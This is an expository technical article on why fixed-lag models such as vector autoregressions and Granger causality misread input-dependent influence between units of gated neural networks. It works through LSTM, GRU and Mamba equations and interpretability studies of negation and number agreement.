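# Context-dependent influence between neural network units, and why fixed-lag models misread it

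## Activation time series and the fixed-lag model

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units. Each unit computes one number, its activation, from the activations of other units, using weights set during training. When the network processes a sequence, such as a sentence or a sensor signal, every unit produces a new activation at each step, and recording these gives one time series per unit. Researchers sometimes analyze these series the way neuroscientists analyze brain recordings, inferring from the numbers alone which units influence which others, and after how many steps.

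The standard tool for such inference in economics and neuroscience is a linear model that predicts each series from past values of all the series at fixed delays, or lags, with constant coefficients. This model fits many trained networks badly because they contain gates and attention, which multiply one signal by another, so the strength of an influence (and sometimes its delay) changes with the input.

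### What counts as time

In a recurrent network, one lag is one update of the hidden state, a vector of unit values. The network updates this state once per step by a rule of the form $h_t = \Phi(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the current input and the function $\Phi$ is the same at every step. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes such a network as a discrete-time dynamical system.

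Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have no such loop. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and every layer computes a vector for every token position. One unit's values across positions form a series, and the values in it depend on one another. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied learned features, which are directions that a second network extracts from the activations, and found that feature values at earlier tokens help reconstruct the activations at later ones. The benefit vanished when training used shuffled activations.

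Within one pass through the text, a unit's value depends on lower layers at the same and earlier token positions, but not on its own layer at earlier positions. So a link at a lag of one token between two units in the same layer cannot be a direct connection. Either something in the lower layers feeds both units, or the model generated the text and one unit influenced the other through those tokens.

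The third option is to treat depth as time. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, and one can follow that vector from the first layer to the last. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) did this for Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer language model. They recorded the stream twice per layer at the last token, which gave 64 steps for each of 4,096 units, and found that most units correlate strongly from one step to the next. But each layer has its own weights, so there is no obvious reason for a coefficient to stay the same from layer 3 to layer 30, and 64 steps are too few to fit a model with many coefficients without pooling many inputs.

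### The vector autoregression

Let $y_t$ be the vector of all $N$ recorded units at step $t$, with means subtracted. A vector autoregression (VAR) with $p$ lags is the model

$$y_t = \sum_{k=1}^{p} \Phi_k\, y_{t-k} + e_t .$$

Each $\Phi_k$ is an $N \times N$ matrix. Its entry $\Phi_k(i,j)$ is the change in the predicted value of unit $i$ when the value of unit $j$ from $k$ steps ago increases by 1 and all other past values stay the same. The residual $e_t$ is the actual values minus the predicted values.

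Least squares picks the coefficients that make the sum of squared residuals smallest. Put the values to be predicted in the rows of a matrix $Y$, and the matching past values, all $Np$ of them, in the rows of a matrix $X$. The solution is

$$\hat{B} = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top Y ,$$

where $\hat{B}$ stacks the transposed $\Phi_k$. Each column of $\hat{B}$ is a separate regression for one target unit. The number of coefficients is $N^2 p$, which grows quickly: the 4,096 units of Llama's residual stream need almost 17 million for a single lag. With large $N$, analysts therefore usually add a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero.

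The fit describes the process as a whole only if the series is stationary. *Salesforce CausalAI Library* (2023) defines stationarity for Granger analysis as having the same mean at every step and a covariance between two steps that depends only on how far apart they are. A VAR also has to be stable, meaning that disturbances die out. With one lag, this requires every eigenvalue of $\Phi_1$ to have absolute value below 1.

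Language-model activations are not stationary along the token axis. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured how strongly activations correlate with earlier ones in two language models and found that the pattern changes with position in the text. They also found that up to 80% of the variance of a token's activation vector lies in the space spanned by the previous 500 vectors. This is only weak evidence about how well a vector autoregression (VAR) would predict activations, because the projection chooses new weights for every token and a VAR has to use the same weights throughout.

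### Granger causality and transfer entropy

Suppose the question is whether unit $j$ influences unit $i$. Granger causality compares two predictions of $i$: one uses the past of every recorded unit, the other leaves out the past of $j$. The usual measure is the log ratio of the two residual variances,

$$F_{j\to i} = \ln \frac{\operatorname{var}(\text{residual without } j)}{\operatorname{var}(\text{residual with } j)} .$$

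$F_{j\to i}$ is zero when the past of $j$ adds nothing to the prediction of $i$, and positive otherwise. In a correctly specified VAR, it is zero exactly when $\Phi_k(i,j) = 0$ at every lag (Elvira, 2026, *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*).

Transfer entropy replaces variance with uncertainty. Write $H$ for entropy, $y_j^-$ for the past of $j$, and $z^-$ for the past of any other units that the analyst conditions on. Then

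$$T_{j\to i} = H(y_{t,i} \mid y_i^-, z^-) - H(y_{t,i} \mid y_i^-, y_j^-, z^-) .$$

This quantity, which does not assume linear dependence, is the conditional mutual information between the next value of $i$ and the past of $j$, given the past of $i$ and of the other units.

For Gaussian variables, Granger causality is twice the transfer entropy, $F_{j\to i} = 2\,T_{j\to i}$, as Barnett, Barrett and Seth proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (2009). The entropy of a Gaussian variable is a constant plus half the logarithm of its variance. The constants cancel in the subtraction that defines $T_{j\to i}$, leaving half the log ratio of the residual variances.

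According to *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010), a stationary Gaussian autoregressive process must be linear, so nonlinear refinements of Granger causality gain nothing on Gaussian data. It follows that if a network's activations form a stationary autoregressive process with multiplication in its update rule, they are not jointly Gaussian. Transfer entropy and linear Granger causality can then differ, and transfer entropy can detect influences that the linear measure misses. However, transfer entropy is harder to estimate. Barnett and colleagues note that naive estimates, which divide the range of values into bins, often fail to converge to the right answer, whereas linear Granger causality has a known large-sample distribution and hence a simple significance test.

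A two-unit example shows the arithmetic. Let a source $s$ drive a target $r$:

$$r_{t+1} = 0.5\, r_t + 0.4\, s_t + \text{noise}, \qquad s_{t+1} = 0.8\, s_t + \text{noise},$$

with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 in each equation. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, solved this system in closed form. The source has variance $1/(1-0.8^2) \approx 2.78$, and its squared correlation with the target's current value comes to 0.29. The full model leaves a residual variance of 1. If the analyst drops the source, the target's own coefficient rises from 0.5 to 0.72, because the fit credits the target's past with part of the source's effect. Only the remainder shows up as extra error: $0.4^2 \times 2.78 \times (1 - 0.29) \approx 0.32$. So Granger causality is $\ln 1.32 \approx 0.27$, and transfer entropy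 is half that, about 0.14 nats. (Letting the smaller model use the target's whole past, not just its last value, changes these figures only in the third decimal place.)

### What the model assumes

The first assumption is that effects are linear, so doubling a source's deviation from its mean doubles its contribution. Units that pass their inputs through a saturating curve violate this assumption as soon as those inputs leave the middle of the curve.

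Effects must also be additive, which rules out interactions such as gating, where one source's contribution depends on another's value. Additivity is separate from linearity, since a model can give each source a nonlinear effect and still sum those effects. Tank, Shojaie and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series*, warn that additive models can miss interactions between predictors, and therefore miss entire connections.

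The coefficients must also be constant across time steps and inputs. A stationarity test cannot establish this, because an influence that switches on and off at random with fixed probabilities can still produce a stationary series.

The analyst must also know the longest lag. If $p$ is too small, Elvira explains, the effects of the omitted lags leak into the remaining coefficients and can create false links, while an influence spread thinly over many lags can go undetected. Experimenters can occasionally fix the longest lag by design. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models*, had language models answer the same 30 questions 50 times, and each answer could draw only on the previous round's answers to the other 29. They measured twelve features once per round, so no influence could skip a round and one lag was enough, which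 is not guaranteed for ordinary text.

Finally, the recordings must include every relevant unit. Elvira simulated a chain of five units, each driving the next, and hid the third. Granger analysis found the two real links among the visible units but added three false direct ones. More data strengthened the error. The test statistic for the false direct link from the second unit to the fourth grew from 19 with 2,000 samples to 800 with 50,000. The second unit does affect the fourth, but only through the hidden one, so the analysis was wrong only in calling the link direct. A hidden common cause is a more serious problem, because the analysis can then report a link between two visible units even though changing one would not affect the other.

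Unlike brain recordings, activations from a trained network have practically no measurement noise, because software reads them directly. In another of Elvira's simulations, such noise cut the share of true links found to 38%. A trained network is also deterministic for a given input; *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a causal model with no randomness beyond the input. Leaving aside deliberate randomness such as sampling the next token, the residual $e_t$ of a VAR fitted to activations therefore consists of the current input, the unrecorded units, and the error of the linear form, rather than noise inside the network. The input drives many units at once, often over several steps, so it is an obvious candidate for the hidden common cause.

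### Three senses of "influence"

Granger causality and transfer entropy measure how much the source's past improves prediction of the target, so they depend on how much the source varies in the data. In the two-unit example, reducing only the standard deviation of the source's noise to a tenth lowers Granger causality from 0.27 to about 0.004, although the coefficient is still 0.4. Correlation between units also lowers Granger causality. In brain-imaging data from ten people, Cattafesta and colleagues found that conditioning on all other recorded regions left the one-lag Granger measure 73% below the response implied by the coefficients of the same fitted linear model.

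Local sensitivity is a different quantity. It is an entry of the Jacobian,

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial\, y_{t+1,i}}{\partial\, y_{t,j}} ,$$

evaluated at one particular state and input: how much unit $i$ changes at the next step per tiny change in unit $j$ now. In a one-lag VAR the Jacobian equals $\Phi_1$ everywhere. In a real network it varies from state to state, and how to summarise it becomes a choice. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), a study of a simulated zebrafish brain, set the external inputs to zero and averaged the Jacobian over eleven probe states, because derivatives vanish where units saturate. That yields one tidy connection matrix. It also averages away any dependence on context.

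The third sense is the effect of an intervention, in which an experimenter sets a unit to a chosen value, runs the rest of the network forward, and sees what changes. The experimenter can set the unit to zero or copy in its activation from a run on another input. Interpretability researchers call the second method activation patching. In the two-unit example, adding 1 to the source at one step raises the target by 0.4 at the next step and by 0.52 at the step after, because both units carry the disturbance forward. The total effect therefore peaks at lag two, even though the model has coefficients only at lag one.

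In a smooth network, the Jacobian predicts the effect of a small intervention but may not predict the effect of a large one. Replacing an activation $a$ with $a + \delta$ changes an output score $M$ by $M(a+\delta) - M(a)$, but the derivative gives only the linear estimate $\nabla M \cdot \delta$. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the gap to curvature, the second-order term. The errors can also be very uneven across components. In a test on the language model GPT-2 in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

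Neuroscientists mostly have to rely on prediction. They can intervene, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) presents activation patching as the analogue of optogenetics, which switches chosen neurons with light. But nobody can compute derivatives through a brain or rerun it from an identical state with one cell changed, whereas anyone who has a trained network's weights can routinely do both with the network.

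Inferring influence from recordings takes far fewer model runs than measuring it by intervention. Exact patching takes one intervention per component per prompt, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so 4,096 units on 1,000 prompts would need about four million runs. Recording the same units takes 1,000 runs, and one fit then covers every pair at every lag. Derivatives take less compute than interventions, since a single backward pass gives the sensitivity of one output to all components, but a full Jacobian still needs a pass for every target unit, and again for every new state. Recordings also suit an outside analyst, who may have stored activations but no means of running the model. Mechanistic Validity's *C07 — Granger Causality*, an entry in an online collection of interpretability tests, treats layer depth as time and recommends the method because it takes little compute and works on any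 recorded trace. The entry also warns that common inputs from the residual stream can produce links with no mechanism behind them.

The reliability of such links depends partly on what the network was doing during the recording. *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026) inferred connections in simulated neuron cultures with a variant of transfer entropy and compared them with the true wiring. Accuracy depended on both the network's dynamics and its layout, so an inferred connection can appear or disappear while the wiring stays the same. For an analyst who uses a VAR to decide which pairs to test by intervention, missing a link is worse than inferring a false one, because a false link wastes one experiment while a missed link never gets tested.

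## What it means for influence to depend on the input

Influence is input-dependent when the Jacobian entries of a trained network vary in a way that no fixed curve applied to the source can reproduce. Variation alone is not enough, because an entry also changes with the source's own value when the source's effect levels off at high values. An analyst can capture that change by replacing the straight line with a curve.

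### A definition

Write the network's update as $y_{t+1} = \Phi(y_t, x_{t+1})$, where $x_{t+1}$ is the new input. Suppose source $j$ acts on target $i$ through a fixed curve $f$, so that

$$y_{t+1,i} = f(y_{t,j}) + (\text{terms without } y_{t,j}).$$

Then $J_{ij} = f'(y_{t,j})$, which depends only on the source's own value. *Function-Valued Causal Influence in Nonlinear Time Series* (2026) analyses additive models of this kind, with one function per source. Bussmann, Nys and Latré (2020) fit the functions with neural networks in *Neural Additive Vector Autoregression Models for Causal Discovery in Time Series*. A VAR is the special case in which every function is a straight line.

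The influence of $j$ on $i$ is input-dependent if $J_{ij}$ takes different values in two situations where $y_{t,j}$ is the same. Something else must then differ between the two situations, either another unit or the input, and that something is the modulator, $m$. For a smooth network the condition is

$$\frac{\partial^2 y_{t+1,i}}{\partial y_{t,j}\,\partial m} \neq 0$$

somewhere in the region that the data cover. Friedman (2024), in *Function Trees*, defines an interaction between two variables in essentially this way, by squaring the mixed derivative and averaging it over the data. If a variable interacts with no other, he notes, the function splits into a curve in that variable plus a remainder.

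For example, in $r_{t+1} = 0.5\,r_t + \tanh(s_t)$ the source $s$ has a nonlinear but fixed effect on $r$. In $r_{t+1} = 0.5\,r_t + m_t s_t$ the Jacobian entry is $m_t$, and knowing $s_t$ does not help predict $m_t$. In the definition, "input" includes the network's state, because the state carries the effects of earlier inputs.

A mixed derivative is the same in either order of differentiation, so the analyst chooses which variable to call the source and which the modulator. With gates the choice is usually easy, because a gate is a number between 0 and 1 that scales something else.

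Ecologists have used the same idea for some time. In *Tracking and forecasting ecosystem interactions in real time*, Deyle, May and colleagues (2016) treat interactions between species as quantities that change with the ecosystem's state. In *Characterizing control between interacting subsystems with deep Jacobian estimation*, Eisen, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) use the Jacobian to describe how one area of a trained recurrent network controls another, and how context changes that control.

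### Saturation, drift and common causes

Three other things can look like input-dependent influence in a recording, and each has a borderline case.

Ordinary nonlinearity is hardest to separate from input-dependent influence in a "vanilla" recurrent network, which has no gates. Its rule is $h_t = \tanh(U h_{t-1} + W x_t + b)$, and its Jacobian entry is $(1 - h_{t,i}^2)\,U_{ij}$. Because the tanh applies to the sum of all incoming signals, a strong signal from one source pushes the unit towards its limit and weakens the influence of all the others. This is input-dependent influence by the definition above, but a mild form of it. The factor $1 - h_{t,i}^2$ is never negative, so it cannot reverse an influence within one step. It is also the same for every source of a given target, so it cannot strengthen one source relative to another. An analyst can undo the nonlinearity by applying the inverse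 tanh to the recorded activation, which gives a linear function of the previous state and the input. In general, no such transformation exists for a gated unit, because its next value is a sum of products.

Influence drifts when the same state and input produce different effects early and late in a recording. Drift cannot occur in a network with frozen weights, though a recording that spans several stages of training can show it. An effect that always occurs at the same position is harder to classify. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) reports that a network trained to classify reviews gave extra weight to the first words of every review. Plotted against position, this would look like drift, but it came from the network's learned initial state, which resembled the state after a word like "extremely" and faded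 as the network processed more words. Removing the relevant part of the initial state reduced the number of correct classifications on the test set by 68, while removing a random part had no such effect. The effect is therefore input-dependent influence, although a model whose coefficients change with position would describe it well enough.

An unrecorded common cause is especially misleading when the false link it produces changes with context. Suppose a hidden unit $u$ with variance 1 drives both $s_t$ and $r_{t+1}$ with strength 1 in one context and 0 in the other, and each also receives independent noise of variance 1. An analyst who fits the two contexts separately will find that $s$ predicts $r$ with a coefficient of 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second. The context changes only the two links from $u$, and the Jacobian entry from $s$ to $r$ is zero in both contexts, but the fitted coefficients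 look like evidence of a gate between $s$ and $r$. Recordings of $s$ and $r$ alone cannot distinguish this case from a real gate, but a derivative or an intervention can.

### Gates in the LSTM and the GRU

The long short-term memory network (LSTM) has two kinds of state, a cell state $c_t$ that stores information and a hidden state $h_t$ that the rest of the network reads. Its equations are

$$f_t = \sigma(W^f x_t + U^f h_{t-1} + b^f), \qquad i_t = \sigma(W^i x_t + U^i h_{t-1} + b^i),$$

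$$o_t = \sigma(W^o x_t + U^o h_{t-1} + b^o), \qquad g_t = \tanh(W^g x_t + U^g h_{t-1} + b^g),$$

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ hold the learned weights on the input and on the previous hidden state, and the vectors $b$ hold learned constants. The sigmoid function $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each cell's old content remains. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate $g_t$, the proposed new content, enters each cell. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of each cell's content passes into the hidden state.

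Now take one cell $a$ and ask how it responds to a hidden unit $b$ from the previous step. The old content $c_{t-1,a}$ stays fixed in this derivative, but $f_t$, $i_t$ and $g_t$ all depend on $h_{t-1}$. The derivative of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ and that of $\tanh$ is $1-\tanh^2$, so the product rule yields

$$\frac{\partial c_{t,a}}{\partial h_{t-1,b}} = i_{t,a}(1-g_{t,a}^2)\,U^g_{ab} \;+\; c_{t-1,a}\,f_{t,a}(1-f_{t,a})\,U^f_{ab} \;+\; g_{t,a}\,i_{t,a}(1-i_{t,a})\,U^i_{ab}.$$

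The term with $U^g_{ab}$ is the direct influence, in which unit $b$ changes the candidate and the input gate scales that change. The other two terms exist because the gates also depend on earlier activity. Unit $b$ changes the forget gate through $U^f_{ab}$ and so alters how much of the cell's old content remains, which makes this term proportional to that content. Unit $b$ also changes the input gate through $U^i_{ab}$, and that term is proportional to the candidate.

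These extra terms can outweigh the direct one. Let both gates equal 0.5 and the candidate 0, with $U^g_{ab} = 1$ and $U^f_{ab} = 2$. The direct term is 0.5 and the forget-gate term is $0.5\,c_{t-1,a}$. When $c_{t-1,a} = 2$, the total influence is 1.5, and when $c_{t-1,a} = -2$, it is −0.5. The influence changes sign even though the source and the gates have the same values in both cases.

The remaining one-step derivatives are simpler. With $h_{t-1}$ fixed, a cell's influence on its own next value is just the forget gate, $\partial c_{t,a}/\partial c_{t-1,a} = f_{t,a}$, and other cells have no direct influence on it. For the hidden state,

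$$\frac{\partial h_{t,a}}{\partial h_{t-1,b}} = o_{t,a}\,(1-\tanh^2 c_{t,a})\,\frac{\partial c_{t,a}}{\partial h_{t-1,b}} + \tanh(c_{t,a})\,o_{t,a}(1-o_{t,a})\,U^o_{ab},$$

which again has a part that the gate scales and a part that runs through the gate. An analyst who records only $h_t$ leaves out the cell state, and with it a modulator of most of these influences.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) manages with one state vector and two gates, an update gate $z_t$ and a reset gate $r_t$:

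$$z_t = \sigma(W^z x_t + U^z h_{t-1} + b^z), \qquad r_t = \sigma(W^r x_t + U^r h_{t-1} + b^r),$$

$$n_t = \tanh(W^n x_t + U^n (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b^n), \qquad h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1-z_t)\odot n_t .$$

Here $n_t$ is the candidate. For two different units $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{\partial h_{t,a}}{\partial h_{t-1,b}} = (1-z_{t,a})(1-n_{t,a}^2)\Big[U^n_{ab}\,r_{t,b} + \sum_k U^n_{ak}\,h_{t-1,k}\,r_{t,k}(1-r_{t,k})\,U^r_{kb}\Big] + (h_{t-1,a}-n_{t,a})\,z_{t,a}(1-z_{t,a})\,U^z_{ab}.$$

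A unit's influence on itself has the same terms plus $z_{t,a}$. Two gates scale the direct term, which contains $U^n_{ab}\,r_{t,b}$. The target's update gate scales everything that enters through the candidate. The source's reset gate scales what the source sends to every target, which a saturating unit cannot do. *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* (Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab, 2020) derived both Jacobians in matrix form.

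### A network that learned to process "not"

The equations show that gates can make influence depend on the input, but not that trained networks use this ability. The clearest demonstration that they do is Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's 2020 study of recurrent networks that classify reviews as positive or negative.

They began with a toy language whose rules they knew. Ordinary tokens, such as "awful", "bad", "the", "good" and "awesome", had values from −2 to 2. One modifier, "extremely", doubled the value of the next token, and another, "not", flipped the sign of the next four. They trained networks to output the running total of these values over random sequences of 50 tokens. The trained GRU stored the total as a position along a line of nearly stable states. Ordinary tokens moved the state along this line, whereas modifiers pushed it off the line, for one step after "extremely" and for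 four after "not". While the state was off the line, the same token had a different effect on the output.

For real text they used a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. Nobody had listed its modifier words in advance, so they searched for them with the input Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the input word. They computed it once at a state $h^*$ on the line and once at the state $h^{\text{mod}}$ that the network reached from there after reading a candidate modifier:

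$$\Delta J^{\text{inp}} = \left.\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x}\right|_{h^{\text{mod}}} - \left.\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x}\right|_{h^*}.$$

This difference directly measures input-dependent influence, with the next word as the source and the state left by the previous word as the modulator. It was small for most of the 10,000 most common words. It was large for words such as "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", and for less obvious ones such as "two" and "poisoning". After "not", positive words raised the prediction less than usual or even lowered it, and negative words lowered it less than usual or even raised it.

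The modifiers shared a simple mechanism. Two components explained 96.2% of the variance among the states that followed modifier words, with negators in one part of the plane and intensifiers in another. After a single modifier, the state relaxed back to the line over 5 to 10 steps. Removing a three-dimensional modifier subspace from the state at every step lowered accuracy about as much as shuffling the words did, while removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. However, the two largest components of the network's overall activity did not contain these departures from the line, so an analyst who keeps only the largest components before fitting a model could easily discard the modulator.

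Shuffling the words of each review lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4 percentage points. That drop is larger than the GRU's lead over a bag-of-words model, which adds up one fixed weight per word and ignores order. The GRU scored 95.84% and the bag-of-words model 93.57%. Presumably the modifiers in a shuffled review still take effect, but on the wrong words.

To check that they had found the main mechanism, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added it to the bag-of-words model. They let 400 modifier words, and the beginning and end of the document, change the weights of nearby words, with an effect that faded exponentially. On Yelp reviews, this model reached 95.63%, recovering just over 90% of the GRU's advantage. A version in which modifiers could only scale the existing weights, with no separate adjustment for each word, reached 94.76%, recovering about half of the advantage. The full model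 recovered less on IMDB film reviews, where the GRU barely beat the bag of words and the best network was an LSTM at 91.59%. It scored 90.75%, closing about 60% of the LSTM's lead over the bag of words.

All the gated networks in the study processed modifiers in a similar way, but the vanilla network did not. It scored below the bag-of-words model on Yelp, and shuffling made no difference to it. The study attributes this to training difficulties rather than a lack of capacity, since a vanilla network can in principle implement the same mechanism over several steps.

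### Later evidence on negation

Sun and Lu (2022), in *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence*, confirmed the difference between gated and ungated networks with a different method. They approximated each update as $h_t \approx g(x_t) + A(x_t)\,h_{t-1}$, where $A(x_t)$ is the Jacobian at a hidden state of zero, so it depends only on the current word. They put "not" before 73 positive and 47 negative adjectives. In the GRU and LSTM, the term for the two-word phrase usually had the opposite polarity to the adjective alone, while a model built on the vanilla form of $A$ failed on negative adjectives. In this account, the adjective modifies the effect of "not". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo describe the same interaction with the source and modulator swapped, so that "not" modifies the adjective.

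Sun and Lu also trained the approximation as a standalone model, and it predicted the next word almost as well as the full GRU. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 111.1 on a standard news corpus, against 110.1 for the GRU. So a network can do this task nearly as well when its modulation depends only on the current word, which helps an analyst who has the text but not the gate values.

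Both studies concern small recurrent networks, not transformers. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) gives only anecdotal examples of individual GPT-2 neurons that depend on context in this way, including one that activates on "hesitate" after a negation. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) systematically studied Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They argue that negation does not fit an additive account, because "not" on its own carries no information about the answer. The models mainly use attention to combine "not" with the word it negates into a new representation, so that "not gas" promotes "solid". To a lesser extent, they also suppress the original concept.

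The same study found that inserting "not" shifted the preference between two answers in the right direction at least 95% of the time across six open-weight models, yet the models preferred the correct answer to a negated prompt only 45 to 58% of the time. Attention in later layers kept promoting the answer to the unnegated prompt, and blocking that attention raised Llama's accuracy from 50.5% to 67.8%. A model can therefore contain a context-dependent influence that a cruder one often outweighs at the output, so the output alone is a poor guide to whether the context-dependent influence is present.

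### When a gate does no harm

If a gate never changes, a fixed-lag model absorbs it into the coefficient. Livi (2025), in *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks*, shows this for a simple network in which one gate sets the update rate of all units. With a constant gate, the Jacobian is a rescaled version of the ungated one plus a constant multiple of the identity matrix. An extra term appears only when the gate depends on the state.

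For a gate that does vary, what counts is the size of its variation relative to its mean. Let a gate $m$ with mean $\bar m$ and variance $v$ multiply a source $s$ that has mean zero and is independent of the gate. Then $m s = \bar m\, s + (m - \bar m)\, s$. The first part is an ordinary linear effect, and the second is a pure interaction that no fixed coefficient on $s$ can capture. The interaction's share of the variance is

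$$\frac{v}{\bar m^2 + v}.$$

A gate with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.05 has a share of 0.3%, which is negligible for most purposes. A gate that is fully open half the time and shut otherwise has a share of 50%. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) points out that a product of two variables is a pure interaction only if they are uncorrelated and both have mean zero. Gates lie between 0 and 1, so their mean is never zero, and a linear fit will usually find at least part of a gated influence.

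Influence can still depend on the input when gates are saturated. When a gate is close to 0 or 1, the factor $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ is tiny, so the terms that run through the gate nearly vanish from the Jacobian. But if the gate jumps between the two extremes, the direct term still switches on and off.

Theoretical work suggests that gates can have little effect in a GRU before training. Can and colleagues found that gating has minimal consequences in a randomly initialised GRU near zero activity. *Recurrent neural networks* (2024) fed a sentence from Wikipedia to a GRU at initialisation and found that input-dependent gates barely changed how a unit's influence on itself decays, particularly when the initial settings gave the network a long memory. These results may not apply to the sentiment GRU, which acquired its modifiers through training.

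An interaction can also be small on average but large at particular steps. Suppose a gate equals 0 on the steps after "not", which make up 1% of the recorded steps, and 0.9 on all others. The interaction accounts for about 1% of the variance, and a fixed-lag model would fit well overall. But on the steps after "not", it would show an influence that does not exist.

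## How gates change the delay of an influence

A gate scales the strength of an influence at each step. Its values multiply over many steps, and the product determines how long the influence lasts. Gates also control the effective delay, the lag at which the influence affects the rest of the network in a given context.

### Products of forget gates

An LSTM cell's new content is its old content times the forget gate, plus whatever the cell writes at that step. Applying this rule $k$ times shows that the share of the content of cell $a$ at step $t$ that survives to step $t+k$ is

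$$S_k = f_{t+1,a}\, f_{t+2,a} \cdots f_{t+k,a}.$$

(The content can also affect later gates and candidates through the hidden state. The product leaves out that indirect route.) If the gate has a constant value $f$, then $S_k = f^k$, and the half-life is

$$k_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln f}.$$

A gate of 0.5 gives a half-life of 1 step, 0.9 gives about 7 steps, and 0.99 gives about 69. Raising the gate from 0.9 to 0.99 is a small change in a one-step fit, but it makes the memory last about ten times as long. A single step with a gate of 0 erases the memory completely.

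Other units see the cell only through its output gate. Along the direct route,

$$\frac{\partial h_{t+k,a}}{\partial c_{t,a}} = o_{t+k,a}\,(1-\tanh^2 c_{t+k,a})\,S_k .$$

If the output gate stays shut for nine steps and opens at the tenth, the influence appears in the hidden state at lag 10, even though the content was in the cell the whole time.

Learning such variable delays helps a network cope with inputs that arrive at different speeds. Livi derives a gate from this requirement. If a signal arrives at half speed, the network has to update half as fast to pass through the same states. If the speed changes along the way, the update rate must change too, so the network has to compute it from the current state and input. The resulting unit keeps a share $1-g_t$ of its old value at each step and replaces the rest, recomputing $g_t$ each time.

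### An LSTM that waits for the verb

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019, *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*) studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia text, and found a delay that depends on grammar. In a sentence such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", the network has to carry the plural of "boys" past the singular "car" to predict "greet" instead of "greets".

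Two units stood out when each unit was set to zero in turn. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun in between fell from 92% to 48%, which is about chance. Without unit 988, accuracy on sentences with a singular subject and a plural noun in between fell from 87% to 54%. So unit 776 carries plural subjects over long distances, and unit 988 carries singular ones.

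The gates of both units followed the same pattern in these sentences. When the network read a subject whose grammatical number matched the unit's, the forget gate dropped and cleared the cell, while the input gate opened and the cell stored the number. The input gate then closed, though not completely at the next word, so the second noun could not overwrite the first. The forget gate stayed close to 1 until the verb, and the output gate opened when the network had to predict the verb. The verb came one to five words after the subject noun in the test sentences, so the effective delay of a cell that holds its content until the verb changes with that distance.

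The likely modulator is unit 1150. Its activity stayed high from the subject to the verb and dropped right afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb came between them. Its weights to the forget gates of the two number units were strongly positive, 8 and 11 standard deviations from the average incoming weight. Its weights to their input gates were strongly negative, 16 and 7 standard deviations from the average. While unit 1150 is active, it pushes the number units toward retaining their stored values and blocking new input. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), a follow-up, also attributes the timing of both storage and release to syntax units.

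The evidence that unit 1150 controls the delay is its weights and timing. Silencing it alone did not consistently reduce accuracy to chance, so other units may also control the delay. Lakretz and colleagues also silenced a group of syntax units, which reduced accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun more than silencing random groups of the same size, though the difference was only marginally significant in one of the five tests.

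A fixed-lag model would have trouble with this circuit. Only the subject's number should affect the verb, but the word four places before the verb may be the subject or some other noun, and a coefficient at lag four averages over both cases. The network also has a second route for short distances, through at least ten units that store the number of the latest noun, and the model would have to describe both routes with the same coefficients.

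### Decay rates that depend on the token

Selective state-space models have token-dependent decay built into their architecture. The best known is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023. Each channel in a Mamba layer keeps several state values, and each value follows a rule of the form

$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\, h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t\, x_t , \qquad A < 0 .$$

Here $x_t$ is the channel's input and $A$ is a learned negative constant. The layer computes the step size $\Delta_t$ and the write weight $B_t$ for each token from that token's vector. Since $\Delta_t$ is positive, the factor $e^{\Delta_t A}$ lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a forget gate.

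The resemblance can be exact. Mamba sets $\Delta_t = \ln(1+e^{a_t})$, where $a_t$ is a linear function of the token's vector. With $A=-1$, the decay factor is

$$e^{-\ln(1+e^{a_t})} = \frac{1}{1+e^{a_t}} = 1-\sigma(a_t),$$

which is one minus an ordinary sigmoid gate.

After $k$ tokens, the surviving share is $e^{A(\Delta_{t+1}+\dots+\Delta_{t+k})}$. The state therefore halves when the step sizes add up to a fixed total, not after a fixed number of tokens. With $A=-1$, halving takes about 69 tokens at a step size of 0.01, or one token at a step size of about 0.69. In earlier state-space models the step size was a learned constant, so a fixed-lag model would have had the right form for the state.

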